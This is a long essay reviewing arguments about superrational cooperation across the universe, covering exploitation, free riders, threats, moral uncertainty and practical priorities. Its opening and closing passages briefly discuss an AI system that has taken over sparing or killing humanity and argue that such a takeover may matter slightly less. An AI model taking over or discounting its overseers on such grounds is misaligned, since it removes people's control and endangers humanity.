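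Distant cooperators also have to care about the powerless more than a little. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers a case in which humans are powerless. An AI system that had taken over might leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone, because distant agents wanted it to. But those agents would have to value the survival of civilisations like ours more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. The case for helping a hen depends on a similar comparison, and some cooperators may prefer that you spend the money on art.

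Preventing suffering may get substantial weight in the compromise. Finnveden suggests that people's ideas of a good future may be complicated and peculiar to humans, while concern about suffering may be common across the universe. Suppose ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but your decisions correlate with theirs only half as strongly. The superrational case for reducing suffering would then be five times as strong as it would be if the two groups were the same size and you correlated equally with both. Even so, a hen's weight in the compromise depends on how many cooperators care about her and how much power they have, so her suffering would count for nothing if none of them cared, however bad it was.

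### Caring about them directly

Someone who cares about the hen herself doesn't need any of this. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky's example of two philosophers. One recommends selfishness because he thinks markets turn it to everyone's benefit, and the other recommends altruism because nice people do better in life. Only the first seems to care about others. Superrational cooperation is more like the second philosopher's altruism, since you adopt other people's aims to further your own.

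If you care about others' welfare, you have a direct reason to help a hen or a baby. If you care about satisfying preferences, you also have a reason to protect whales for the sake of someone who campaigns against whaling. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik notes that the argument for respecting others' moral views is stronger for people who think moral preferences matter even when the people who hold them never find out whether they were met. This concern can extend to people who are dead, far away or firmly opposed to superrationality.

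How much you should give up to help someone depends on how much you care about her. If you value a benefit to her at 30% of what the same benefit would be worth to you, you should sacrifice up to 30% of that worth to help her, whether or not anyone is watching. But this gives you no reason to help if you don't care about her.

### Being unsure what matters

People who don't care about a group may still be unsure whether they should. In Ord's example, Paul eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that he is wrong. Giving up meat would be a sacrifice of 1 unit, and he thinks it would do 20 units of good if animals do matter. The expected good is 2 units, which is more than the sacrifice, so he has a reason to give up meat even if Victoria offers him nothing. If the probability that he is wrong is *p*, he should sacrifice up to *p* times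 the good he would do in that case.

Other people's views can affect this probability. Tomasik points out that you would have held different values if you had been born with different genes or grown up somewhere else, and that you may later adopt some of those values. The first point is not very persuasive by itself, since with a different upbringing you might also have believed that the Earth was flat. His stronger argument is that other people's beliefs are some evidence of what an idealised version of you would believe after hearing arguments and learning things you may never come across.

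The main objection is that there may be no moral facts for Paul to be wrong about. He could then say that he knows what he cares about, and that he doesn't care about animals. Oesterheld notes that MacAskill's account of moral uncertainty assumes moral realism, which Oesterheld rejects.

One reply draws on Tomasik's idea of an idealised self. Even without moral facts, Paul can be unsure what he would care about if he understood animals better or thought about the question longer. Oesterheld, for example, is unsure what he should count as morally relevant suffering in minds as small as those of insects.

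This reply works only for someone who wants to act on the values she would reach after more thought. Someone who regards any change in her values as corruption can reject it. How much evidence other people's views provide also depends on how they came to hold them. If a million people all learned a belief from the same church, their agreement is not much more evidence for it than one person's belief would be.

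Paul's calculation also depends on the figure of 20, and he has no obvious way to compare the good of sparing animals with the pleasure of eating them. If he chose 2,000 instead, a one-in-a-thousand chance that animals matter would be enough to make him a vegetarian. Superrational cooperators face much the same problem when they try to put different agents' values on one scale, so this difficulty doesn't favour either argument.

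Like superrationality, moral uncertainty gives you a reason to help in secret and without repayment, but it also applies directly to animals, young children and causal decision theorists. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that she would come to share a view should make sacrifices for it of up to 5% of the benefit. That is more than she should sacrifice for a single stranger on superrational grounds if their choices match only 51% of the time. Superrationality can justify much larger sacrifices when many agents are strongly correlated, as when you gave up 10 units so that three strangers could each have 4.

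Superrationality can also support helping values that you are certain are worthless. If no amount of reflection would persuade you that a universe full of paperclips would be good, moral uncertainty gives you no reason to make any. But you could still have a superrational reason to make a few if a paperclip maximiser somewhere reasons as you do, even if it could never do anything for you itself.

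These reasons can also add up. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden first asks how much we would value helping a random civilisation's values without superrationality. He estimates in *Implications of ECL* that superrational cooperation makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how AI systems treat alien civilisations. He acknowledges that this estimate depends heavily on his intuition that we would care a little about aliens' values anyway. If someone gave those values no weight to begin with, the starting value would be zero, and no multiple could describe the difference.

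## Can cooperators be exploited?

A club that organises the fair while its rival stays at its own booth ends up worse off than if it hadn't helped. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, Gloor argues that superrational cooperators don't face this risk, because each treats her own decision as a prediction of what similar agents will do. Whatever she learns about her own conduct applies equally to theirs, so he concludes that one side can't cooperate while the other defects.

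A perfect copy of you can't exploit you, because it makes the same choice you do. But suppose your partner matches your choice only 80% of the time, helping her takes 1 from you, and her help is worth 2 to you. You average 0.6 if you help and 0.4 if you don't, so helping is the better choice. But one time in five when you help, she won't, and you will lose 1 and get nothing back.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a stricter standard, under which a program is unexploitable if it never cooperates when its opponent defects. The programs it describes meet this standard in a one-time game by reading the opponent's source code and proving what it will do. Superrational cooperators can't meet it, because they don't inspect anyone. As Gloor says, their method involves no reasoning about agents who decide differently from them. It gives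 them a reason not to cheat agents like themselves and a reason to expect that those agents won't cheat them, but it doesn't stop other agents from cheating them.

How much this matters depends on how a cooperator might lose out. Others might pretend to help, exempt themselves, benefit from help without taking part, or deliberately exploit someone who keeps cooperating.

### Pretending to help

When people reward the help they see, someone who convincingly pretends to help earns the same reward with less effort. Oesterheld gives the example of governments that tout international agreements that achieve little.

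Suppose the Emacs club can work on its own booth every year while appearing to organise the fair. It gets 20 a year instead of 10 for as long as the Vi club believes it. Once the Vi club finds out, both clubs stay at their booths for good and get 7.5. If *q* is the probability that the Vi club finds out after any given fair, pretending is worth

12.5/(1 − δ(1 − *q*))

more than permanent neglect, and honest organising is worth 2.5/(1 − δ) more. The Emacs club should therefore be honest if

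*q* ≥ 4(1 − δ)/δ.

When the next fair counts 0.9 times as much as this one, the Emacs club does better by pretending if the risk of discovery is below 44% a year. That threshold falls to 21% at 0.95 and 4% at 0.99. So a group with a long future has reason to be honest even if it is good at keeping secrets, while a group that will soon disband may not.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik accepts that his stronger reasons for niceness mostly depend on other people seeing what you do, but he still advises against secretly harming other value systems. One slip could ruin your reputation, and your deception might show in ways you don't notice. He thinks it is best to become someone who actually wants to help, whether or not anyone finds out. In his view, you don't always have to cooperate, but you shouldn't go out of your way to hide it when you don't.

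Tomasik admits that there may be "a little bit of faith" in this advice. He defends it by pointing out that nearly every culture has something like the Golden Rule or the law of karma, which would be surprising if the policy were bad for the people who followed it. This is weak evidence, because everyone benefits from persuading other people to be good in private, even if being good in private doesn't benefit the person doing it. His point about leaks is more convincing, but it depends on there being a leak, and a vote swapper alone in a polling booth can break her promise with almost no risk. Tomasik's remaining argument is that she would be a better partner in general if she were the kind of person who kept her promise.

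Oesterheld argues that looking cooperative can't get you any help from a distant agent, because she never sees your conduct. If you decide to pretend, that is evidence that agents who reason like you are pretending too, in which case they do nothing for your values. Secret help is worth as much as public help, because the evidence comes from your decision itself.

This also applies to half-hearted cooperation. Suppose Hofstadter's game is played by 20 exact copies, with an extra option that adds $1 to each of the other players' winnings and $2.50 to your own. If you choose this option, so do all your copies, and each of you gets $21.50 instead of the $38 you would get by cooperating fully. Oesterheld warns against talking at length about cooperation without trying hard to achieve anything for others. He also warns against spending time worrying about how others might cheat, since doing so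 is evidence that similar agents are wasting their time in the same way.

But this removes the motive to pretend only for people who accept the argument. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor acknowledges that someone confident the idea will never work may have an incentive to fake enthusiasm for it. He thinks doing so would be terrible, but for ordinary reasons, such as the damage to honest discussion.

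Gloor's own practical proposal could reward faking. He suggests starting with the value systems found on Earth and weighting each by how many of its supporters are seriously interested in multiverse-wide cooperation, and by how influential they are. A campaign could therefore attract more help by getting its members to say they are interested. He would then adjust the weights towards what people would value without accidents of history, perhaps using surveys that include sceptics. This would make faking less rewarding, though he doesn't propose it for that purpose.

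People nearby could exploit us by misrepresenting their beliefs, because we might use what they profess as evidence about what distant cooperators want. Distant agents can't deceive us, because nothing they say or do reaches us.

### "Cooperate, unless your name is Dennis"

Someone who accepts superrationality might still hope to find a rule that favours her, as Dennis does in Oesterheld's example. If he defected while the other 19 players in Hofstadter's game cooperated, he would get $43 and each of them would get $36.

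The rule fails because decisions correlate through the reasons behind them. In Oesterheld's example, you see a friend hurt her right arm, bandage it with her left hand and call a doctor. A few days later, another friend hurts his left arm. She bandaged her right arm because it was bleeding, so you expect him to bandage his left arm, not his right arm or hers.

The other players have no reason to exempt people named Dennis from cooperating, but each has a similar reason to exempt herself. If they all act on that reason, they all defect, and Dennis gets $5.

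Some exceptions differ from Dennis's. A player who can do almost nothing for anyone else's values can excuse herself on the grounds that nobody should make a large sacrifice for a tiny benefit. She would want the others to follow that rule too and would lose little if they did, whereas Dennis would lose heavily if the others adopted his real rule.

An exemption is harder to spot when it doesn't mention anyone by name. Gloor calls it "superrationalizing" when you follow a different rule from the one you think you are following. He imagines two groups of cooperators, the Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other value systems share, and the Complicatedists, whose priorities are unusual and difficult to work out. The Straightforwardists decide not to think too hard about the compromise and to do whatever benefits many value systems, while the Complicatedists decide to take great care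 that the compromise never harms a minority.

Both rules sound impartial, and each group expects others to follow the rule it chose. But the Straightforwardists are comfortable with crude reasoning because it favours them, and the Complicatedists are cautious because they are a minority. Agents in other positions don't share those reasons, so they will probably choose rules that suit them. Each group then loses some of the gains it expected.

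The Complicatedists could also make the opposite mistake by working on a popular project that does nothing for their own values and trusting that someone better placed will make the effort to help them. Gloor points out that if they never look for chances to help other unusual value systems, they have little reason to think anyone else does. Popular projects are easy to find and often bring status, and the groups that benefit from them have even less reason to look beyond them.

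Promises to yourself can fail in the same way. You might decide to roll a die five times and spend a year on an obscure value system if every roll is a six. The chance is 1 in 7,776, so the promise is easy to make. But if you wouldn't give up the year, your promise is evidence only that other agents are making promises they wouldn't keep. You then get less than you expected because your own commitment was false, even though nobody cheated you.

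### Free riders

Most agents in a large universe may never have thought about superrationality, and many of them will benefit from cooperation without contributing. Oesterheld thinks this doesn't matter as long as enough other agents are correlated with you, even if 99.99% are not.

But the share of the cooperators' help that reaches your values also matters. In the earlier example, you can produce 10 units for your own values or 4 for each of three strangers, and everyone who cooperates makes the same choice. If all the strangers are cooperators, your values get an average of 12 units when everyone helps. If a share *f* of the strangers are free riders whose values no cooperator holds, your values get only 12(1 − *f*). Helping is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in six strangers are free riders.

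The more good helping does, the more free riders there can be before it stops being worthwhile. If helping does 100 times as much good as working for your own aims, it is worthwhile as long as less than 99% of that good goes to free riders. With Oesterheld's figure of 99.99%, helping would have to do more than 10,000 times as much good, assuming that helpers can't tell free riders from cooperators and that the two groups share no values.

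Free riders and cooperators probably do have values in common, and this is the best reply on Oesterheld's behalf. If you reduce suffering for the sake of cooperators who care about it, free riders who care about it benefit too, and the cooperators get no less. Free riders take something away only if they have aims that cooperators don't share, because a planet you fill with paperclips for them can't also be used for art.

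You could leave out values that only non-cooperators hold, as Oesterheld allows, but this solves the problem only to the extent that you can identify those values.

A partner who cooperates sincerely can also get more than she contributes. Treutlein gives an example with three players who each get 3 if they work only for themselves. The first two can do a lot for each other and for the third, but she can do very little for them. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the first two get about 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67. If the first two cooperated only with each other, they would get 5 each and the third would get 3.

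She hasn't cheated, but the two main contributors do worse by including her, so they have reason to leave. They could each get 5 by adopting a compromise in which they do nothing for her. Whether they should depends on how sure they are of their own position. If they might be the weaker partner in some other group, they have the same reason to include her as a strong civilisation has to spare a weak one.

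### An opponent who takes advantage

A superrational cooperator may also face someone nearby who doesn't cooperate. Oesterheld examines this with a prisoner's dilemma between two players, here called Mira and Karl. Each gets 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose their two value systems are equally common among superrational cooperators elsewhere, and nobody else's values are affected. A cooperator with no stake in the game would want to make the total of Mira's and Karl's payoffs as large as possible, since each of them has allies far away whose help she hopes for. If Mira accepts superrationality, she has the same aim:

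| Outcome | Mira's own values get | Karl's values get | Total, which Mira now maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Mira cooperates | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only Karl cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever Karl does, Mira's cooperation takes 1 from her own values and adds 2 to his. She should therefore cooperate in a one-time game even if she is certain he will defect. Karl rejects superrationality and cares only about his own payoff, so he defects and gets 3, while Mira's own values get nothing.

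Mira's cooperation makes sense by her own reasoning. She cooperates for the sake of distant agents who share Karl's values, and she expects similar agents to help her values too. Gloor says that a cooperator who cheated someone like Karl might gain locally but would lose the benefits of cooperation everywhere else. Karl expects no such loss, so this argument gives him no reason not to cheat her. If she is wrong about the distant agents, he has simply taken advantage of her.

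She gives Karl this much only because she counts his values as heavily as her own. If she gave them less than half the weight of her own, she would defect, because the 2 units he gains from her cooperation would be worth less to her than the 1 unit she gives up. The weight depends on how common his values are among the distant cooperators, so he can't raise it by being stubborn.

Mira's choice also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a lone cooperator gets −2 instead of 0, perhaps because a disarmed country suffers badly when its rival keeps its weapons. The total payoff is then 1 if only one side cooperates and 2 if both defect. Mira would now cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, even in a one-time game. Oesterheld makes the related point that in a game like this, an outsider who persuades only one side to cooperate does more harm than good.

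### Why a cooperator may have to punish

If Mira and Karl play the original game repeatedly and she always cooperates, he has no reason to stop defecting. Their payoffs then total 3 in every round, though they would total 4 if both cooperated. Oesterheld therefore suggests that Mira might punish defection to some extent, as successful players do in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. He doesn't say how much, and he notes that researchers have barely studied the game in which only one player counts both sides' payoffs.

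With these payoffs, Karl gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. If he then goes back to cooperating and Mira retaliates by defecting in the next round, he gets 0 instead of 2. If she retaliates with probability *x*, and the next round counts δ times as much as this one, his expected loss exceeds his gain when 2*x*δ is greater than 1. When δ is 0.9, she can make defection unprofitable by retaliating against at least 56% of his defections and forgiving the rest.

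Mira has less reason to punish than an ordinary player does. Someone who cares only about her own payoff gains immediately by defecting against a defector, because she gets 1 instead of 0. When Mira does the same, the total falls from 3 to 2, so she has reason to do it only if it changes what Karl does later. If one round of punishment makes him cooperate from then on, each later round is worth 4 instead of 3, and she makes up the loss after one such round if she values later rounds in full. If he never changes, each round of punishment lowers the total by 1 with no later gain.

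Karl may work this out too. If he knows that Mira prefers being cheated to mutual defection, he can keep defecting and wait for her to give in. An ordinary player using tit for tat doesn't have this problem with a constant defector, because she does better by continuing to defect. So a superrational cooperator can be easier to exploit than an ordinary one, unless she has a reputation for punishing or can commit to punishing in advance.

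If Mira punishes Karl, that isn't necessarily evidence that distant agents are abandoning the compromise. If she retaliates only enough to restore cooperation, she can expect similar agents to follow the same rule, and she would want them to. If she really retaliates because she enjoys winning, her stated rule is an exemption like the Straightforwardists'.

Mira can also check whether Karl reciprocates. Gloor warns that checking may break the correlation between two people's decisions, but he doubts that people on Earth are correlated strongly enough for this to matter much. Mira wasn't relying on a correlation with Karl anyway, and she learns very little about the distant agents who share his values by watching him.

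### Turning yourself into a defector

A cooperator could try to become an agent who always does the opposite of the others, so that she would defect when they cooperated, but similar agents might be making the same change. Oesterheld points out that she would also have to learn somehow what the others had decided. And she would have to cooperate whenever they defected. In Hofstadter's game, if the other 19 players sent D, she would have to send C and would win nothing, while an ordinary defector would have won $5.

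### Being wrong about who is like you

Cooperators are more likely to lose by overestimating how similar other people are to them. For example, two people may feel that they think alike because they have read the same essays on superrationality, but Gloor warns that sympathy for the idea is only a small part of how a person reasons. He thinks it may be extremely rare for two people to be similar enough that they should cooperate in a one-time prisoner's dilemma, even if both knew exactly how similar they were.

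Suppose Mira cares only about her own payoff and plays Karl's game once against a fellow enthusiast. If they make the same choice with probability *m*, whichever choice she makes, she can expect 2*m* from cooperating and 3 − 2*m* from defecting, so she should cooperate if *m* is above 75%. If she believes *m* is 90%, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. But if her partner has decided to defect regardless, she gets 0 from cooperating and would have got 1 from defecting. Her partner also has an incentive to tell her that they are alike.

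The same error can do harm even when nobody is dishonest. If DiGiovanni is right about which agents correlate most, someone who decides to help other value systems may lose more help from her own allies than she gains from the other side, even though no one there has cheated or even knows about her.

### Threats

Threats are a problem even for agents whose decisions are strongly correlated. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if both pursue their own interests. One of them can threaten an action that would lower her own payoff to 2 and the other player's to −3. If they compromise using the Nash solution and treat the threat as what will happen without a deal, she gets 4.75 and he gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 he would have got if they had never looked for a compromise.

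Treutlein proves that such a result can be a stable pattern of correlated choices, so correlation alone doesn't rule it out. His main reply is that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. If someone commits to a threat, the threatened player shouldn't accept it as the starting point for a fair deal. Treutlein also doubts that people can always make such threats credible, since carrying one out would hurt them too. He thinks threats probably matter even less between distant agents than in ordinary bargaining, but he leaves the question open.

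Superrationality gives a cooperator some further reason not to give in to threats. If she gives in, that is evidence that similar agents do too, which makes threats more rewarding. But refusing leaves her worse off if the other side carries out its threat. In Treutlein's example, the threatened player would end up with −3.

A superrational cooperator could also find it harder than anyone else to ignore a threat from someone nearby. Once she has adopted the aims of many distant agents, an opponent can pressure her by threatening to damage things she would not otherwise have cared about.

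## What changes in practice

Someone who accepts superrational cooperation will mostly do things they already have ordinary reasons to do, such as sharing information with rival groups and keeping promises to them. Gloor reaches this conclusion in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* because we can't study distant civilisations, so our best guide to what they want is what people on Earth want. He compares Earth to a television channel picked at random, which probably resembles at least some of the others. Some distant agents should therefore share values with people here, and you can help those agents by helping value systems you already know.

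Familiar value systems are also easier to help. Finnveden points out in *Implications of ECL* that you can support the people who hold them, take their advice and avoid conflicts with them. With aliens, you have to guess what they want, such as more space rather than less. Adding value systems to the compromise doesn't necessarily get you more help. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor notes that the more value systems each cooperator has to think about, the less attention she can give yours.

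### Working for somebody else's cause

Gloor's minimal version can still be demanding. He thinks that if your talents and position let you do an extraordinary amount for another value system, you should perhaps work on nothing else. Tomasik's heuristic would never require that, but an ordinary trade might. Ben spends all ten of his working days on hens because Anna records the dying language for him in return. Gloor's cooperator would help the other value system without such an agreement.

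He gives the example of someone whose advice influences what other people work on. She could steer them towards her own priorities or advise them in a way that serves every cooperator's values, which might mean researching values she doesn't share. Ordinary concern for her reputation would keep her from blatant bias, but the superrational reason to be impartial also applies to bias too slight for anyone to notice.

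Gloor suggests picking a value system at random each month, spending an hour thinking about how to help it, and carrying out any good idea that would take little effort. The first hour spent on a neglected value system probably achieves much more than the hundredth. He also suggests that people who want to cooperate this way meet and divide up the work according to who is best placed to do what.

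Gloor would compare your abilities with those of other people on Earth, because he thinks it is hopeless to compare them with those of agents in unknown parts of the universe. Zach Stein-Perlman goes further in an April 2026 post, listed on LessWrong's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* page, and proposes that each universe produce the goods in which it has the greatest comparative advantage.

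It is safer to work on projects that your own and other value systems support, because you will still have done something for your own values if you are wrong about superrationality. Gloor thinks that working on causes you don't share could produce especially large gains, but you then need more confidence that the argument works.

Buhler doubts that anyone can have that confidence. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, he fully accepts superrational cooperation in theory, but he thinks Alice should carry on as before because she can't guess what the agents correlated with her want. This is a strong objection to her giving up her career for somebody else's cause. It matters much less for cooperation that ordinary reasons also support, because she loses little there even if Buhler is right.

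### Counting the same benefit twice

When you have both ordinary and superrational reasons to do something, you can easily count the same benefit twice. Suppose the Emacs club organises this year's fair and the Vi club responds by organising the next one. The Emacs club should count that help once, as repayment, and not again on the grounds that the two clubs think alike. Gloor stresses that people you deal with on Earth are not the partners that multiverse-wide cooperation depends on.

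The benefits you expect from distant agents are separate from what your neighbours give you in return, so you can add the two together, leaving out any help the distant agents would have given anyway. Suppose a favour sets your values back by 10 units, and you expect your neighbours to return 6. You also estimate that distant agents who do similar favours will add 7. The total of 13 is more than 10, so the favour looks worthwhile.

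But suppose 4 of those 7 units come from agents whose own neighbours repay them well. These agents would do the favour even if they had never heard of superrationality, so your decision gives you no reason to expect more help from them. Only the other 3 units count, so your total is 9, which is less than you give up by doing the favour.

Superrationality therefore changes your decision only when ordinary reasons alone don't justify helping, but ordinary reasons plus the help from distant agents do. If your neighbours had returned 11, you would have done the favour anyway.

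### The tug-of-war over values

Many groups spend money trying to make other people care more about something, which Oesterheld compares to a tug-of-war with ropes for welfare, art, knowledge, freedom and so on. Suppose you care unusually strongly about suffering and live in a civilisation whose concern for it is about average. If you try to make people care more about suffering and less about nature, that is evidence that distant agents who care less about suffering are pulling their own civilisations the other way. You all put in a lot of effort, and values barely change overall.

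He allows an exception for a civilisation whose values are far from the average among superrational cooperators, because the cooperators could all gain a little by moving its values towards that average. But nobody knows what the average is, and a campaigner could easily persuade herself that her own society is far from it.

Finnveden makes the same argument with two factions that can either compete for influence or work on something they both want, such as preventing a catastrophe. Suppose an hour of campaigning gains your faction 1 unit of influence and takes 1 unit from the other, while an hour on the shared project is worth *g* units to each. If nobody else's decision is related to yours, you should switch to the shared project only if *g* is greater than 1.

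Now suppose both factions have equally many members across the universe, and your switching raises the probability that each ally switches by *s* and that each rival switches by *r*. An ally who switches loses you 1 unit and gains you *g*. A rival who switches stops taking 1 unit from you and also adds *g*. With a great many members on each side, switching is worthwhile if

*s*(*g* − 1) + *r*(*g* + 1) > 0,

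which means that *g* has to be greater than (*s* − *r*)/(*s* + *r*).

| How strongly you correlate with rivals, compared with allies | Value the shared project needs, compared with campaigning |
|---|---|
| Not at all | More than 100% |
| A tenth as strongly | More than 82% |
| Half as strongly | More than 33% |
| Equally strongly | Anything above zero |

Rebecca and Christopher got the terms in the last row through an ordinary agreement, because each would give to Oxfam only if the other did. Superrationality matters most when your rivals can't or won't make such an agreement. But if your decisions correlate with theirs only a tenth as strongly as with your allies', superrationality changes what you should do only when the shared project is already nearly as good as campaigning.

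Finnveden believes the argument is sound but doesn't think it affects many decisions now. The contests he considers most important for the future, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, aren't mainly about what the whole universe should be like. His views on who should win depend mostly on who is less likely to cause a catastrophe. He thinks the argument should make more difference to someone intent on spreading one doctrine, such as the view that only pleasure and pain matter.

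### Other people's quarrels

Superrationality may also give you a reason to make peace between groups when you care about neither side's aims and would otherwise have no reason to get involved. Oesterheld imagines two value systems that are common across the universe and in conflict on Earth. Their supporters here find superrationality too speculative to act on, but you could persuade them to cooperate for ordinary reasons. This would help distant cooperators who hold either value system, and your decision to help is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are making peace in conflicts that matter to you.

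Almost everyone has some stake in a serious conflict, however, because wars and lawsuits harm bystanders and successful mediators gain a good reputation. Tomasik's ordinary reasons for being nice already include a slight contribution to international peace. Superrationality adds a reason to settle quarrels that will never affect you, even if nobody will thank you. For example, you might help the Emacs and Vi clubs at a university you will never visit agree on who sets up the tables. Each club gains only 2.5 from cooperating, so it isn't worth much of your time.

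Peace can also hurt others. If two whaling fleets stop fighting each other, they can spend more time hunting whales. Oesterheld gives a much stranger example, in which the survivors of a nuclear war might care less about violence and some distant agents might want societies with such values. Preventing the war would then harm those agents' aims. He doesn't find this very plausible, because it relies on more and weaker assumptions than his other recommendations. He also expects survivors to become more loyal to their own groups, which would make their values less useful to outsiders.

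### Shared concerns, pluralism and reflection

Suppose ten people each divide their time between a private cause and a cause that all ten support. If everyone moves an hour from their private cause to the shared one, each private cause loses one hour and the shared cause gains ten. Oesterheld thinks superrational cooperators can gain this way by favouring concerns that are common across the universe, such as justice, welfare and freedom.

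An ordinary coalition also has reason to spend its budget on things its members agree about. But a coalition of patriots could agree to spend everything on their own country, while distant cooperators have no particular reason to care about that country. Oesterheld therefore recommends encouraging people to bring their concern for outsiders closer to their concern for their own nation or species. He adds that many particular loyalties have about as many opponents as supporters. Many people like Marxism or Islam, for example, but many others dislike them, so it isn't clear that the compromise would favour either.

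Some people would lose from moving resources to shared causes because they have no shared concerns. Others may care almost entirely about their own well-being until they are comfortable, so moving resources before then could leave them worse off by their own standards.

Oesterheld also applies the idea to politics, using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's division of morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He recommends promoting care and fairness, which liberals emphasise, because people usually reserve loyalty and reverence for their own group's leaders and holy things. He acknowledges that the division isn't clear-cut, since progressives and libertarians disagree about what is fair, and someone who thinks nature is sacred might want to protect it on other planets too.

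He also observes that potential superrationalists on Earth are rarely conservative. The recommendation therefore suits most of the people likely to follow it, so it is probably an example of what Gloor calls superrationalizing. Conservatives could accept the general argument and still suspect that Oesterheld has misjudged which of their concerns are common elsewhere.

His advice on pluralism fits less well with his own views, which are mainly utilitarian. He thinks the compromise would work better if people held a mixture of values, because committed utilitarians and their opponents miss out on gains from cooperation. Moral uncertainty already gives people a reason to respect several views besides their own, and superrationality gives that reason even to people who have no doubts.

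Oesterheld recommends promoting moral reflection because he expects many distant agents to want people to act on values they have thought through. But he notes that people may favour reflection mainly because they expect it to vindicate their own views, and they can't all be right. Debate can also make people's opinions more extreme. Moral uncertainty is a simpler reason to reflect, because you may discover you were wrong.

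Gloor suggests that people who are unsure of their values should work for existing value systems instead of spending their time on philosophy. Someone who sees superrational cooperation only as a way to further her own values could hardly follow this advice, because she would first have to know what those values were. The advice makes more sense for someone who expects to stay undecided but wants to do something useful in the meantime.

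### Leaving the details to others

We know far too little about distant values to say how a superrational cooperator should vote on, for instance, legalising marijuana. Oesterheld therefore recommends actions that would help whatever values the compromise turned out to include, such as researching what other agents value and trying to ensure that better-informed successors will cooperate.

He thinks small groups of cooperators should perhaps concentrate on spreading the idea. Someone who convinces two other people adds twice as much help as she could give by herself, and they may convince others in turn. But this works only if the recruits eventually do something besides recruiting. He also expects the supply of people willing to consider such a speculative idea to run out.

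Finnveden also prefers to leave most decisions to future people, who will know more about other value systems and will face immediate choices about what to do with the universe. The obvious way to prepare is to build a healthy civilisation that is good at philosophy, though he admits that "we already knew that was important".

He is more interested in mistakes that would be hard to undo. People might rush to commit because they think whoever commits first will get a better bargain. They might also learn too much too early, like the players who heard the postal clerk's prediction. The ordinary reasons for cooperation are also reasons to avoid hasty commitments, but they are almost never reasons to avoid learning what other groups are doing.

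### Suffering and the settlement of space

Tomasik ends *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, by proposing a compromise between people mainly concerned with suffering and people who want to colonise space. Those concerned with suffering should accept colonisation as long as its supporters work harder to reduce the suffering it involves. Its supporters should focus more on making colonisation humane and well governed, and less on making it more likely.

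Suppose Nora wants to reduce suffering and Felix wants to settle space. Nora can spend a year campaigning against settlement, which would be worth 10 to her values and would take 50 from Felix's. Or she can spend it developing safeguards against suffering in the settlements, which would be worth 8 to her values and wouldn't affect his. If she considers only the direct effects on her own values, she should campaign.

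Ordinary reasons could easily change her mind. If Felix's group found out about her campaign and responded by dropping safeguards worth more than 2 to her, she would do better to work on safeguards herself. But this reason doesn't apply if she can campaign anonymously.

Superrationality could still give Nora a reason to work on safeguards. Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his own, so he concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his. If Nora gives Felix's values 10% weight, her campaign is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the safeguards are worth 8.

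Finnveden's 10% is a rough average across conflicting arguments about how strongly people correlate with those who don't share their values. He is more confident about cooperation between these two groups than in most other cases, because some people in each group have already thought about the argument in similar ways.

A weight of 10% doesn't justify large favours. Suppose Felix asks for help that would take 2 from Nora's values and add 10 to his. On superrational grounds alone, she counts his 10 as 1, so she should refuse. But if the two groups expect to keep working together, and Felix would probably return a favour worth 10 to her, she should help him for ordinary reasons.

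Once Felix's group has settled other planets and no longer needs anything from Nora's, it could abandon the safeguards it promised, and ordinary reasons for cooperation would do little to stop it. But if Felix accepts superrationality, he has to consider distant civilisations where people like Nora are in control and are deciding whether to leave room for the flourishing societies he wants. Breaking his promise would be evidence that they are excluding his values too.

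This may be the most valuable thing superrationality could add to Tomasik's compromise, because he struggled to find a way to enforce such agreements across space. But it works only if Felix's decision correlates with those of the distant people who resemble Nora. DiGiovanni thinks it may correlate mostly with the decisions of other settlers who want what Felix wants. In a later post, he wrote that his sceptical argument "basically holds up".

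Finnveden also suggests that both groups choose their work a little less by their values and a little more by their skills. For example, someone worried about suffering who has a rare talent for preventing pandemics might work on pandemics, while someone with the opposite priorities and talents works on safeguards. The two could arrange this as an ordinary swap if they knew each other.

### Extinction, aliens and AI

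Finnveden considers several other ways superrational cooperation might change people's priorities, but he expects two of the most striking to be minor. First, preventing human extinction might matter slightly less. If a pandemic killed everyone, aliens might eventually settle some of the space that humans would have used, and superrational cooperators would give the aliens' values some weight.

He estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of the space humans could settle. If alien values counted as much as ours, preventing extinction would therefore keep only a third of its value. It would keep only about a tenth if there were also a two-thirds chance that intelligent life would evolve again on Earth. But he would be surprised if alien values deserved more than half the weight of ours, so preventing extinction should keep at least half its value.

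The second change is that stopping an AI system with unintended values from taking over might be slightly less important, because distant AI systems might share those values. Finnveden again expects this to reduce the value of prevention by less than half. Human decisions may be weak evidence of what such systems do, and they might not care about the wider universe or cooperate superrationally. People focused on the far future often have to choose between preventing AI takeover and preventing other causes of extinction, so the two changes partly cancel out.

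He thinks the way AI systems treat alien civilisations could matter more. He also considers designing AI so that, if it ends up with the wrong values, distant AI systems would still approve of some of them. But he finds it very hard to tell which changes would be improvements.

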